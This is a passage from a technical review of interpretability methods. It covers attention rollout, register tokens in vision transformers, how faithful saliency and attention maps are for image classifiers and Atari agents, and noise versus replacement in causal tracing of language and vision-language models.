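Information from input 1 can reach the final vector at position 1 by two paths. It can stay at position 1 (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or move to position 2 in the first layer and back in the second (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). The total is 0.59. For input 2, the total is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix product as this sum over paths. In the example, rollout ranks input 1 first, although the attention weights in layer 2 favour position 2.

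The 0.5 comes from a simplified picture of a layer. Abnar and Zuidema write the update as V + AV, which equals (I + A)V. Each row of I + A adds up to 2, so dividing by 2 gives both parts a weight of 0.5. But a real layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before adding the result to the residual stream, so the added vector may be much longer or shorter than the one already there. Rollout still gives the two equal weight at every position in every layer. It also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons and weights all heads equally. Because its weights cannot be negative, a head that cancels information is counted as passing it on.

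*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) replaces the fixed 0.5 with an adjustable share α for attention. In the example above, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the ranking, changing the result from 0.59 and 0.41 to 0.48 and 0.52. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats "information flow" in rollout as a property of the matrices rather than an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

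### From words to image patches

Rollout needs only a transformer's attention matrices, so researchers could apply it to images once Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020. The 2023 survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* describes rollout as a language method that researchers later extended to vision.

A common vision transformer divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It adds a class token, an extra position whose final vector goes to the classifier. Every attention matrix therefore has 197 rows and columns. To make a heatmap, a researcher takes the class token's row of R, arranges the 196 values for the patches in a 14 × 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. The map is the same whichever class the researcher wants to explain, because the calculation doesn't use the output.

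Many vision papers skip rollout and show only the last layer's attention from the class token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, credit DINO with making these pictures popular. DINO (Caron and colleagues, 2021) trains a vision transformer without labels by having one copy of the network match another copy's output on altered versions of the same picture. Its attention maps often followed the outlines of objects, although it was never given outlines in training. Other researchers built on this with LOST, which uses DINO's internal vectors to find objects without supervision. LOST correctly located an object in 61.9% of the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset.

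DINO's attention maps show only which positions the class token draws on in the last layer, after many layers have mixed information between positions. A map that follows an object's outline doesn't necessarily explain an output. DINO's maps can't explain a classification, because DINO doesn't assign images to named classes during training.

### Tokens that lose their image patch

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, did better on many tasks, but LOST located objects in only 35.3% of the same photographs when Darcet and colleagues ran it on a DINOv2 network. The attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background. In the largest DINOv2 network, about 2% of the output tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They tended to appear at image patches that looked much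 like their neighbours, such as plain background.

To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the network's output.

| Probe | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of its own image patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
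| Type of aircraft, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

High-norm tokens held much less information about their own position and pixels than ordinary tokens did, but far more about the whole image. A probe might identify an aircraft much better from a high-norm token on a patch of empty sky than from an ordinary token chosen at random. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative positions to store and process global information. They did not test the probes on an untrained network, but they compared two groups of tokens in the same trained network, so the probes' own capacity is unlikely to explain the difference.

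The assumption that inputs come in units a person can name failed when tested on the high-norm tokens in DINOv2. A researcher can name the image patch at any position, but in the last layer the vector there may no longer represent that patch. A bright spot on the sky in an attention map may therefore mean that the class token is collecting information about the aircraft.

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The network learns their starting values during training, and the researchers discard the registers at the output. The idea came from language research, where Burtsev and colleagues had added memory tokens to a translation model in 2020. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. Most of the experiments used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

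Registers raised LOST's score on DINOv2 from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. They also raised it from 11.7% to 27.1% on DeiT-III, a network trained with class labels. On OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, they lowered it from 38.8% to 37.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

In a smaller probing experiment, adding a register moved the global information into it. Without the register, a probe on a high-norm token identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time. With it, no high-norm image tokens remained, and a probe on the register was right 71.1% of the time. With four registers, a probe predicted the position of any image token with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for only the ordinary tokens in a network without registers. The assumption therefore held about as well for all image tokens as it had for the ordinary ones.

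### Registers without retraining

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to add a register to a network that has already been trained. In one version of OpenCLIP, high-norm tokens first appeared after the multilayer perceptron in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those tokens' positions. The researchers called the neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm positions register neurons.

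They then tested whether these neurons cause the effect. For each one, they copied its highest activation to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token appeared at the chosen position, and the class token's attention moved there too. The same edit to random neurons had little effect. To imitate a trained register, they added an empty token to the input and moved the activations to it.

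This raised LOST's score on DINOv2 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers, but barely changed it on OpenCLIP (30.8% to 30.9%). The high activations serve some purpose, because removing them altogether instead of moving them lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

Another experiment gives causal evidence that high-norm tokens lose local information. The researchers tested CLIP, OpenAI's original version of the network, on photographs of objects with a misleading word written on top. CLIP labeled the object with the written word 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they covered the word's pixels (7.6%).

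Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the last layer's attention map separates objects from the background. The added register raised the average overlap with hand-drawn outlines from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 network trained with registers had cleaner-looking maps and classified more pixels correctly, but its overlap was 33.9%, lower than that of the version trained without them.

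### The 2026 reassessment

Darcet and colleagues ran most of their detailed analysis on DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments on the largest version, DINOv2-G, and extended them to other networks. Swin and PVT are hierarchical networks with no class token. They reduce the resolution in stages, somewhat like a convolutional network.

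| Claim | DINOv2-G | Other standard vision transformers | Swin and PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Held | Failed for DINOv2-L | Not reported |
| Large networks develop high-norm tokens | Held | Held, but some small ones have them too | Small ones have them too |
| They appear where image patches resemble their neighbours | Held | Held for DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B | Weak for Swin-S, failed for PVT-b2 |
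| They contain less local and more global information | Held | Mostly held | Mixed |
| Registers remove the spots without lowering accuracy | Held | Tested only on DINOv2 networks | Not tested |

In DINOv2-L, an attention map can have a bright spot at a token whose norm is ordinary, so checking norms won't reveal every position that a reader of the map should distrust.

OpenCLIP-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so model size alone does not explain these tokens. Darcet and colleagues had also seen them in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III networks.

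The evidence for the fourth claim is less clear than the researchers' summary suggests. In DINOv2-G, a probe recovered the position of 45.5% of ordinary tokens and 7.6% of high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP-B, it did slightly better on the high-norm tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although its wrong guesses for them were further off on average. In DeiT3-M, the results for the two groups were almost the same. The results for pixels and image class support the claim in all three networks. High-norm tokens predicted the class better than ordinary ones, by about 10 percentage points in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M and 18 points in DINOv2-G.

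In PVT-b2 the pattern reversed. A probe recovered the position of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy, but these tokens were worse than ordinary ones at predicting the class. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to convolutions that preserve spatial information, though there may be a simpler reason. They defined high-norm tokens as the top 2%, which is about one token per image because PVT's final grid has only 49 positions. If that token is nearly always in the same place, the probe could learn the place without finding any positional information in the vector.

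The researchers compared published DINOv2 networks of four sizes with and without registers. With registers, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points at every size, and the spots disappeared from the attention maps they inspected. They had no versions of DeiT3 or OpenCLIP with registers, so the original study's results for those models still need an independent check.

### Do the maps show what the model uses?

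Removing the spots makes an attention map easier to read but doesn't show that the highlighted areas affect the output. To test that, researchers usually change parts of the image and measure the model's response. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked pixels step by step, plot the model's confidence in its prediction, and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area is better because confidence should fall quickly when the pixels the model relies on are removed.

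*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that such cumulative tests sometimes rate random maps as highly as established methods. Its alternative, SaCo, sorts the pixels into ten groups by their score on the map and replaces one group at a time with the picture's average value. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the higher-scoring group has the larger effect on the model's confidence. If so, the difference between their scores counts as positive, and otherwise as negative. SaCo is the sum of these differences divided by the sum of their absolute values.

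Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The map correctly ranks the first group above the other two, which adds the score differences of 0.3 and 0.5. It wrongly ranks the second above the third, which subtracts 0.2. Dividing by the sum of the three differences gives (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.6. A perfect map would score 1, and random maps should average 0.

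| Attention map | SaCo on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 |
| All layers combined (rollout) | 0.25 |
| Last layer, weighted by gradients | 0.38 |
| All layers, weighted by gradients | 0.46 |

These scores are averages over three vision transformers. Attention maps did better than chance, and combining the layers helped, but adding gradients helped much more. Gradients connect the map to a particular class, which attention weights alone do not. The scores also depend on the number of groups. Rollout, for example, scored 0.34 with five groups and 0.20 with twenty.

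Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, isolated the effect of class information. They tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Their preferred test removes image patches from the computation entirely by stopping the transformer from attending to them, rather than painting over them. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.512 for random maps, 0.407 for the last layer's attention and 0.413 for rollout. The two best gradient-based methods both scored 0.336. One was Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients for the chosen class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than both attention methods.

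Much of the advantage of gradient methods may therefore come from targeting a specific class. Rollout also did no better here than the last layer alone, unlike in Wu and colleagues' test. The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the exact ranking may not apply elsewhere. The scores also depended heavily on how image patches were removed. When Poolpol and colleagues painted them black instead, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while random maps scored 0.355.

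Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tried to improve rollout by keeping the heads separate and discarding all but unusually large values. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the deletion score fell from 0.345 to 0.323 (lower is better), a small change given how much the scores varied between pictures. The correlation with where people looked rose from 0.41 to 0.45. A map that matches human gaze is plausible, but a person and a network may rely on different parts of a building. A map can also score well because of its location alone. In another of their tests on ImageNet, a fixed blob in the centre of every picture scored 1.26 and random maps scored 0.02, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

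### Where rollout does not fit

Swin computes attention only within small windows of the picture and classifies from the average of its final vectors, without a class token. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, therefore did not apply rollout to it. There was no class-token row to display, and the windowed matrices do not describe a path between all positions. They used Grad-CAM for Swin and two convolutional networks, and rollout for a small standard vision transformer. (Baxevanakis and colleagues adapted the last layer's map for Swin and PVT by averaging the attention that each position receives, which is a different quantity from attention by a class token.)

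The task was to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. When the researchers removed pixels by setting them to zero, which means background on these maps, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), compared with 0.432 for Grad-CAM on Swin and about 0.5 on the convolutional networks. The order changed when they blurred the pixels instead. Rollout then scored 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks did best with 0.559. Each method ran on a different network, so this is not a direct comparison of methods.

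Jia and colleagues also applied RISE to every network. RISE hides random parts of the input thousands of times and records how the output changes, without using attention or gradients. On the standard vision transformer, RISE scored 0.093 and rollout scored 0.221 in the same training run (lower is better), so rollout had missed pixels that strongly affected the prediction.

On photographs of manufactured products, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings (0.770), meaning its maps were the least accurate at showing which pixels the network depended on. But its maps overlapped most with the actual defects (0.244), so an inspector would probably have preferred them.

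### Two groups of papers

The studies fall into two groups by what they cite. Darcet and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Baxevanakis and colleagues cite DINO for the maps, but not Abnar and Zuidema or either side of the 2019 dispute. Wu and colleagues and Ayyar and colleagues cite Abnar and Zuidema as well as both sides of the dispute, and Jia and colleagues cite Abnar and Zuidema along with Jain and Wallace. The last three studies all test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Here, the studies that cite the critics are also the ones with a control, whereas in speech, citing the critics of probing was a poor guide to whether a study had one. This is probably because the register papers aimed to improve the networks and treated the maps mainly as a symptom, while the others aimed to test explanations.

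The register papers do sometimes interpret the maps, however. Darcet and colleagues plot the attention of individual registers and observe that some attend to different objects in the scene, but they don't test whether those attention weights affect any output. Jiang and colleagues add their register to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned-up map highlights the wrong place, and they present this as insight into the model's behaviour. They had already moved activations and measured the result, but they didn't check whether the answer depended on the attention in that map.

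## Saliency and attention maps in game-playing agents

Researchers who study game-playing agents also lay heatmaps over the network's input, usually a frame from a video game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) followed citations to see how researchers used these maps and counted how often researchers tested their interpretations. They then tested three such interpretations themselves.

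### Four kinds of map

Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The agent receives the screen as pixels and chooses a joystick action. Four kinds of map have become common.

Jacobian maps came directly from image classification. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) applied Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method to a network that computes two quantities. The value is the future reward the agent expects from the current state, and the advantage is how much better or worse each action is than average. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon and the score. The advantage map highlighted little until a car was directly in front.

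Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read and introduced perturbation maps. They blur a small region of the frame I to get a new frame I′, then measure how much the agent's logits π, its raw scores for the actions, change:

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

If the blur changes three logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), S is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives the map.

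Object maps score whole objects. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) find each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then paint over it in the background colour. The object's score is Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a), where Q is the future reward that the network predicts for action a, s is the original screen and s′ is the screen without the object. For example, a cherry scores 3 if removing it lowers Q from 10 to 7, and a ghost scores −2 if removing it raises Q from 10 to 12.

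Attention maps require an agent with an attention layer. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built one in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Its four attention heads each take a weighted average over a 27 × 20 grid of vectors. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives information about the screen only through these averages, so a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. This makes the weights easier to interpret than those of a deep transformer, although earlier layers have already mixed information between neighbouring positions.

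### From 90 papers to 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues searched the papers that cited the sources of these four methods. Of 90 papers, 11 used a map as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, and they made 46 such claims in total. A citation count would therefore have overstated this use about eightfold.

| Kind of map | Claims | Explained behaviour | Had further experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
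| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas. Forty (87%) also explained the agent's behaviour. One was that an agent playing Enduro recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and got ready for the next race. Some claims were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what experiment could show that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

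Three claims (7%) had further support. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. When they turned a formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent steering a submarine did not understand its oxygen meter. They ran more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

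The 46 claims listed by Atrey and colleagues are spread unevenly across the 11 papers. Seventeen come from one paper, by Yang and colleagues, and another 14 come from Greydanus and colleagues and Mott and colleagues combined. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim. Fifteen of the claims come from papers that introduced one of the four maps, so the audit covers researchers who invented the maps as well as those who adopted them.

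The figure of 0 out of 9 for attention maps slightly understates the evidence from Mott and colleagues, who did run experiments. They pasted an extra fish into the pixels of the submarine game Seaquest, and the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. When the fish did not disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. They also zeroed every attention weight below a tenth of the largest, and the agent's scores in four games stayed broadly similar. Neither experiment tests their more ambitious claims, such as that the agent sets up "trip-wires" to detect approaching bullets. But the fish experiment does bear on their claim that the agent attends to enemies, and counting it would raise the totals to 1 of 9 and 4 of 46.

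Greydanus and colleagues had also checked their method by training some agents on screens with extra pixels that gave away an expert's most likely move. The maps highlighted those pixels. This is good evidence that a perturbation map can find a planted cue, but it doesn't test their conclusions about agents trained on the normal game.

### Pixels and game state

A classifier turns one picture into one label, so a single map can cover everything the network did with it, but an agent acts over many frames. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, reported that an agent playing Breakout enters a "tunneling mode" in which part of the wall stays bright on the saliency map for about 70 frames. Each frame's map measures only how the current output would change if the input changed, so the idea that the agent is carrying out a plan comes from the person watching.

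The second difficulty is that blurring part of the screen changes the picture but not the game's internal state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks. The game draws the screen from this state, and no state would produce a blurred ball. The network may therefore respond to an input unlike any in its training, which is also a risk of adding noise in causal patching.

Atrey and colleagues call such a change a distortion. They distinguish it from a change to the game state, which in turn alters the picture. Reflecting the wall of bricks changes the state but preserves the concept of a tunnel. Moving the player may change several relevant things at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

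They edited the state with Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that exposes settings such as the position of every brick. This adapts the matched-pair assumption to games, because the experimenter can change one property and let the game draw a proper screen. The agent may still never have encountered the new state.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A player who knocks a tunnel through the wall can score quickly by sending the ball above it. Strong agents often do this, and their saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel, but that brightness alone doesn't show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

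Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the brightness reflects a learned concept of a tunnel, it should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When they reflected the brick pattern from left to right, the brightness around the tunnel did not keep its pattern or intensity. The same happened when they also reflected the ball and paddle, making the whole scene a mirror image.

They then shifted the bricks sideways in steps. The tunnel dimmed as it moved left and brightened as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have caused the change. They moved the ball and paddle to the far left and repeated the test, but the brightness still did not vary symmetrically with the tunnel's position. They concluded that the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its location.

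For this agent, the test contradicted the assumption that a bright region marks a concept the viewer can name. However, the experiment measured only brightness, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues' wording allows for this, since they say that the hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

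In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to track how far along a memorised route it was.

The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, held it fixed, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps and recorded the agent's reward and the average brightness of the score.

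All four changes affected the reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early. The brightness stayed close to its normal course throughout. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but a viewer could not have used it to tell which changes would do the most harm.

Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness. For object maps, the correlations were 0.274 for resetting, 0.142 for random numbers, 0.041 for a fixed score and 0.119 for counting down. They describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but their table shows that three of the four are significant. The relationship is still weak, since even the strongest correlation for any kind of map, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Some of the relationship may come from the scoring rule, because after a death the researchers set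 the brightness to zero and held the reward at its last value.

The last test concerned enemies, which seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. The researchers first measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved the bright enemies closer or farther away and measured again. A negative correlation means nearer enemies are brighter.

| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
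|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The published figure for enemy 2 in the first column is −0.298, but its p-value fits −0.030, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.)

Atrey and colleagues conclude that brightness and distance are uncorrelated. That conclusion is too strong for the perturbation maps, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near during ordinary play. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only enemy 1 still showed a significant effect, so a viewer could have noticed a real pattern and still been wrong about its cause. The second set of measurements was smaller, especially for enemies 2 to 5, so it might have missed a weak effect.

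The researchers concluded from the audit and the three tests that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which someone then has to test another way. The researchers recommend writing each hypothesis in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result.

### How far the results reach

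The researchers found papers for the audit only through citations to four methods, so they would have missed any paper that used a map without citing its source. They also left out several maps designed for particular networks, and they do not report having a second reader check their labels. Because the 46 claims come from just 11 papers, the 7% figure is only a rough description of the literature up to 2019.

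The experiments used two games and one kind of agent, a convolutional network without memory trained with the A2C algorithm, and none used an attention map. Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent was recurrent, so the tunnel test challenges their style of inference without directly testing their agent. The method also suits recurrent agents less well, because an agent with memory may carry the effects of one edit into the next.

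Still, a few counterexamples are enough to show that the obvious reading of a bright region can be wrong, though not how often it is.

### Replies and later tests

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, objected that Atrey and colleagues' approach relied on inspecting maps by hand. This objection applies more to how Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses than to their tests, which measured brightness inside fixed boxes. Huber and colleagues ran automated tests on agents for four games, using 1,000 states from each.

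Most of the maps passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check. Greydanus and colleagues' map failed because it changed little when the output layer was randomised. Counting only the change in the chosen action, instead of all actions, largely solved the problem.

The other test started with a hidden screen and uncovered the highest-ranked pixels first. A better map should restore the agent's output faster and score higher. For an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, when the hidden pixels were black, maps made by covering squares in black scored 3.08 on the predicted reward and random maps scored 0.53. When the hidden pixels were random colours, the same maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. No method did well on every version of the test. All these tests change pixels, so they can't show whether claims about tunnels or enemies are true.

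No one appears to have repeated the 90-paper audit, although the literature has grown. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps, 15 of them based on attention. The closest study to a repeat, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), covers explainable AI in general and looks for a different kind of evidence. It searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found 128 (0.7%) that evaluated explanations with people.

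Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the original figure as the share of "interpretability claims" that anyone verified, but the audit behind it counted only claims based on saliency maps.

Their own study is the closest thing to a recent test of such maps. They add up a map's values for each object to get a percentage for the ball, the paddle or the bricks. In Breakout, the bricks' share was about 60% for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents were unaffected. Recolouring the wall and the score display made no difference to any of them. The maps had correctly indicated which agents depended on the bricks' appearance, but the study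 covered only four algorithms, which fell into two clear groups, so something else about the training might explain both results.

Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls and gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball that had scored higher on the maps, even after the researchers swapped the colours. This test controls the situation in the game, but it measures whether the maps predict a preference. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the tunnel test by moving an object in the game state and checking whether the map follows it.

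Tools for this are available. *HackAtari* (2024) changes Atari games by editing their memory, for instance to make an opponent stand still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses such variations to expose agents that rely on shortcuts, but it examines how the agents play, not their saliency or attention maps.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether saliency maps and other explanations help people understand agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. A saliency map may accurately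 show what affects an agent's next action but reveal little about a goal that takes hundreds of actions to reach.

Studies of robots have started to address the same problems. *STAR* (2026) alters the hidden states of a vision-language-action model and finds that its attention maps look much the same, so they do not reveal the change. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) masks parts of the camera image and measures the effect on the predicted action, which is still a change to pixels. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) replaces one of the robot's inputs during one phase of a task and measures whether the robot finally succeeds. This accounts for behaviour over time, but it too changes the robot's inputs rather than the scene itself.

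Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more practical test. They plan to break agents, for example by adding 5°C to a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre, and give an AI coding agent an explanation method to help with the repair. They would score the method by comparing the repaired agent's performance with that of an agent repaired without any explanation. They have published the design but no results.

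## Causal patching with images instead of words

Atrey and colleagues avoided unnatural screens by editing the state of a game and rendering the new screen from it. A photograph has no such state to edit, so researchers who use causal patching on networks that process photographs need another way to make the corrupted input. Their choice can change which parts of the network seem to matter.

### Editing a sentence and editing a photograph

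Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a sentence can leave every other token unchanged. Changing only the animal in a photograph of a puppy on grass is harder. A goat has a different outline, casts a different shadow and hides different blades of grass, so there is no obvious smallest edit.

The puppy also covers many patches. In a 24 × 24 grid, an animal that fills a quarter of the picture covers 144. If the researcher restores the vector at only one of those positions, the other 143 still encode a goat, and the output may not change even if the network relies on the animal. Restoring all 144 makes sense only if the goat occupies the same patches.

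Using random noise removes the need for a second picture, and some speech researchers also use white noise as a reference input. The use of noise comes from language research, where researchers also found its main problems.

### Noise and replacement in language models

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of patching that they called causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) to the vectors of the tokens that name its subject. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten noise samples. Then they restored one vector at a time.

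On the original prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, restoring a vector at the last token of the subject raised that probability to 15.0% at the best layer, around layer 15. Meng and colleagues noted that restoring the last vector of the last token always brings back the original answer. The model computes its output from that vector, so a large effect there is expected.

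Zhang and Nanda ran the same kind of test with both noise and replacement names, restoring the multilayer perceptrons of five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but had hardly any peak with replacement. They also tried other numbers of layers, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

The two methods can also identify different attention heads. In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to its vector, then restored one head at a time.

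| Heads (layer.head) | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Found with both corruptions | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | none |
| Found only with replacement | 6.9, 8.11 | none |
| Found only with noise | 0.9, 8.10 | 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |

The paper describes the sets of heads found by noise and by replacement as mostly disjoint. That is a little strong for these results, measured by logit difference, since noise found three of the five heads that replacement found. But earlier and more thorough studies of this task had identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, and replacement found all four while noise found two.

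The sentences about John and Mary suggest why. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers exchanged the names, these heads attended to the other name, so they were still working normally. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them gave a recovery score of 1.04 when the names had been exchanged, but only 0.49 with noise. The noise had apparently damaged parts of the mechanism beyond the information it was supposed to remove.

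On addition problems in another model, GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise, by a factor of up to four. They recommend replacement wherever possible, but they do not conclude that results from noise are wrong, and they accept noise where tokens do not align or have no natural substitutes. That exception seems to cover photographs.

### Noise in BLIP

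*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first causal tracing tool for a model that handles both images and text. The tool was built for BLIP, which answers questions about pictures. BLIP's image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors. Its question encoder processes the question using those vectors through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. A decoder then produces the answer.

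The researchers used a dataset of questions with one-word answers and kept only the questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?". BLIP got 80.23% of these right, compared with 26.30% for locations and 3.27% for counting. (The counting score is so low partly because BLIP writes digits where the dataset expects words.)

Palit and colleagues corrupted the image by multiplying all 577 vectors by noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of ν. This affected the whole picture, including the field behind the cow, whereas Meng and colleagues had added noise only to the subject of the sentence. Palit and colleagues then restored the vector of one question token at one layer and computed a recovery score from the probability of the right answer. They did the same in the answer decoder and averaged the results over 200 questions with ten runs each.

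Only the last of the 12 layers in the question encoder and the last three layers in the decoder had much effect. The researchers suggested that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the end, or that its last layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones.

The design of the test suggests a third explanation. BLIP's question encoder attends to the image again at each layer, so after a restoration at the fifth layer, seven more layers receive the corrupted image and can undo the repair, while no layers remain to do so after a restoration at the last. The result may therefore be closer to the unavoidable effect that Meng and colleagues saw at the last vector than to their peak around layer 15.

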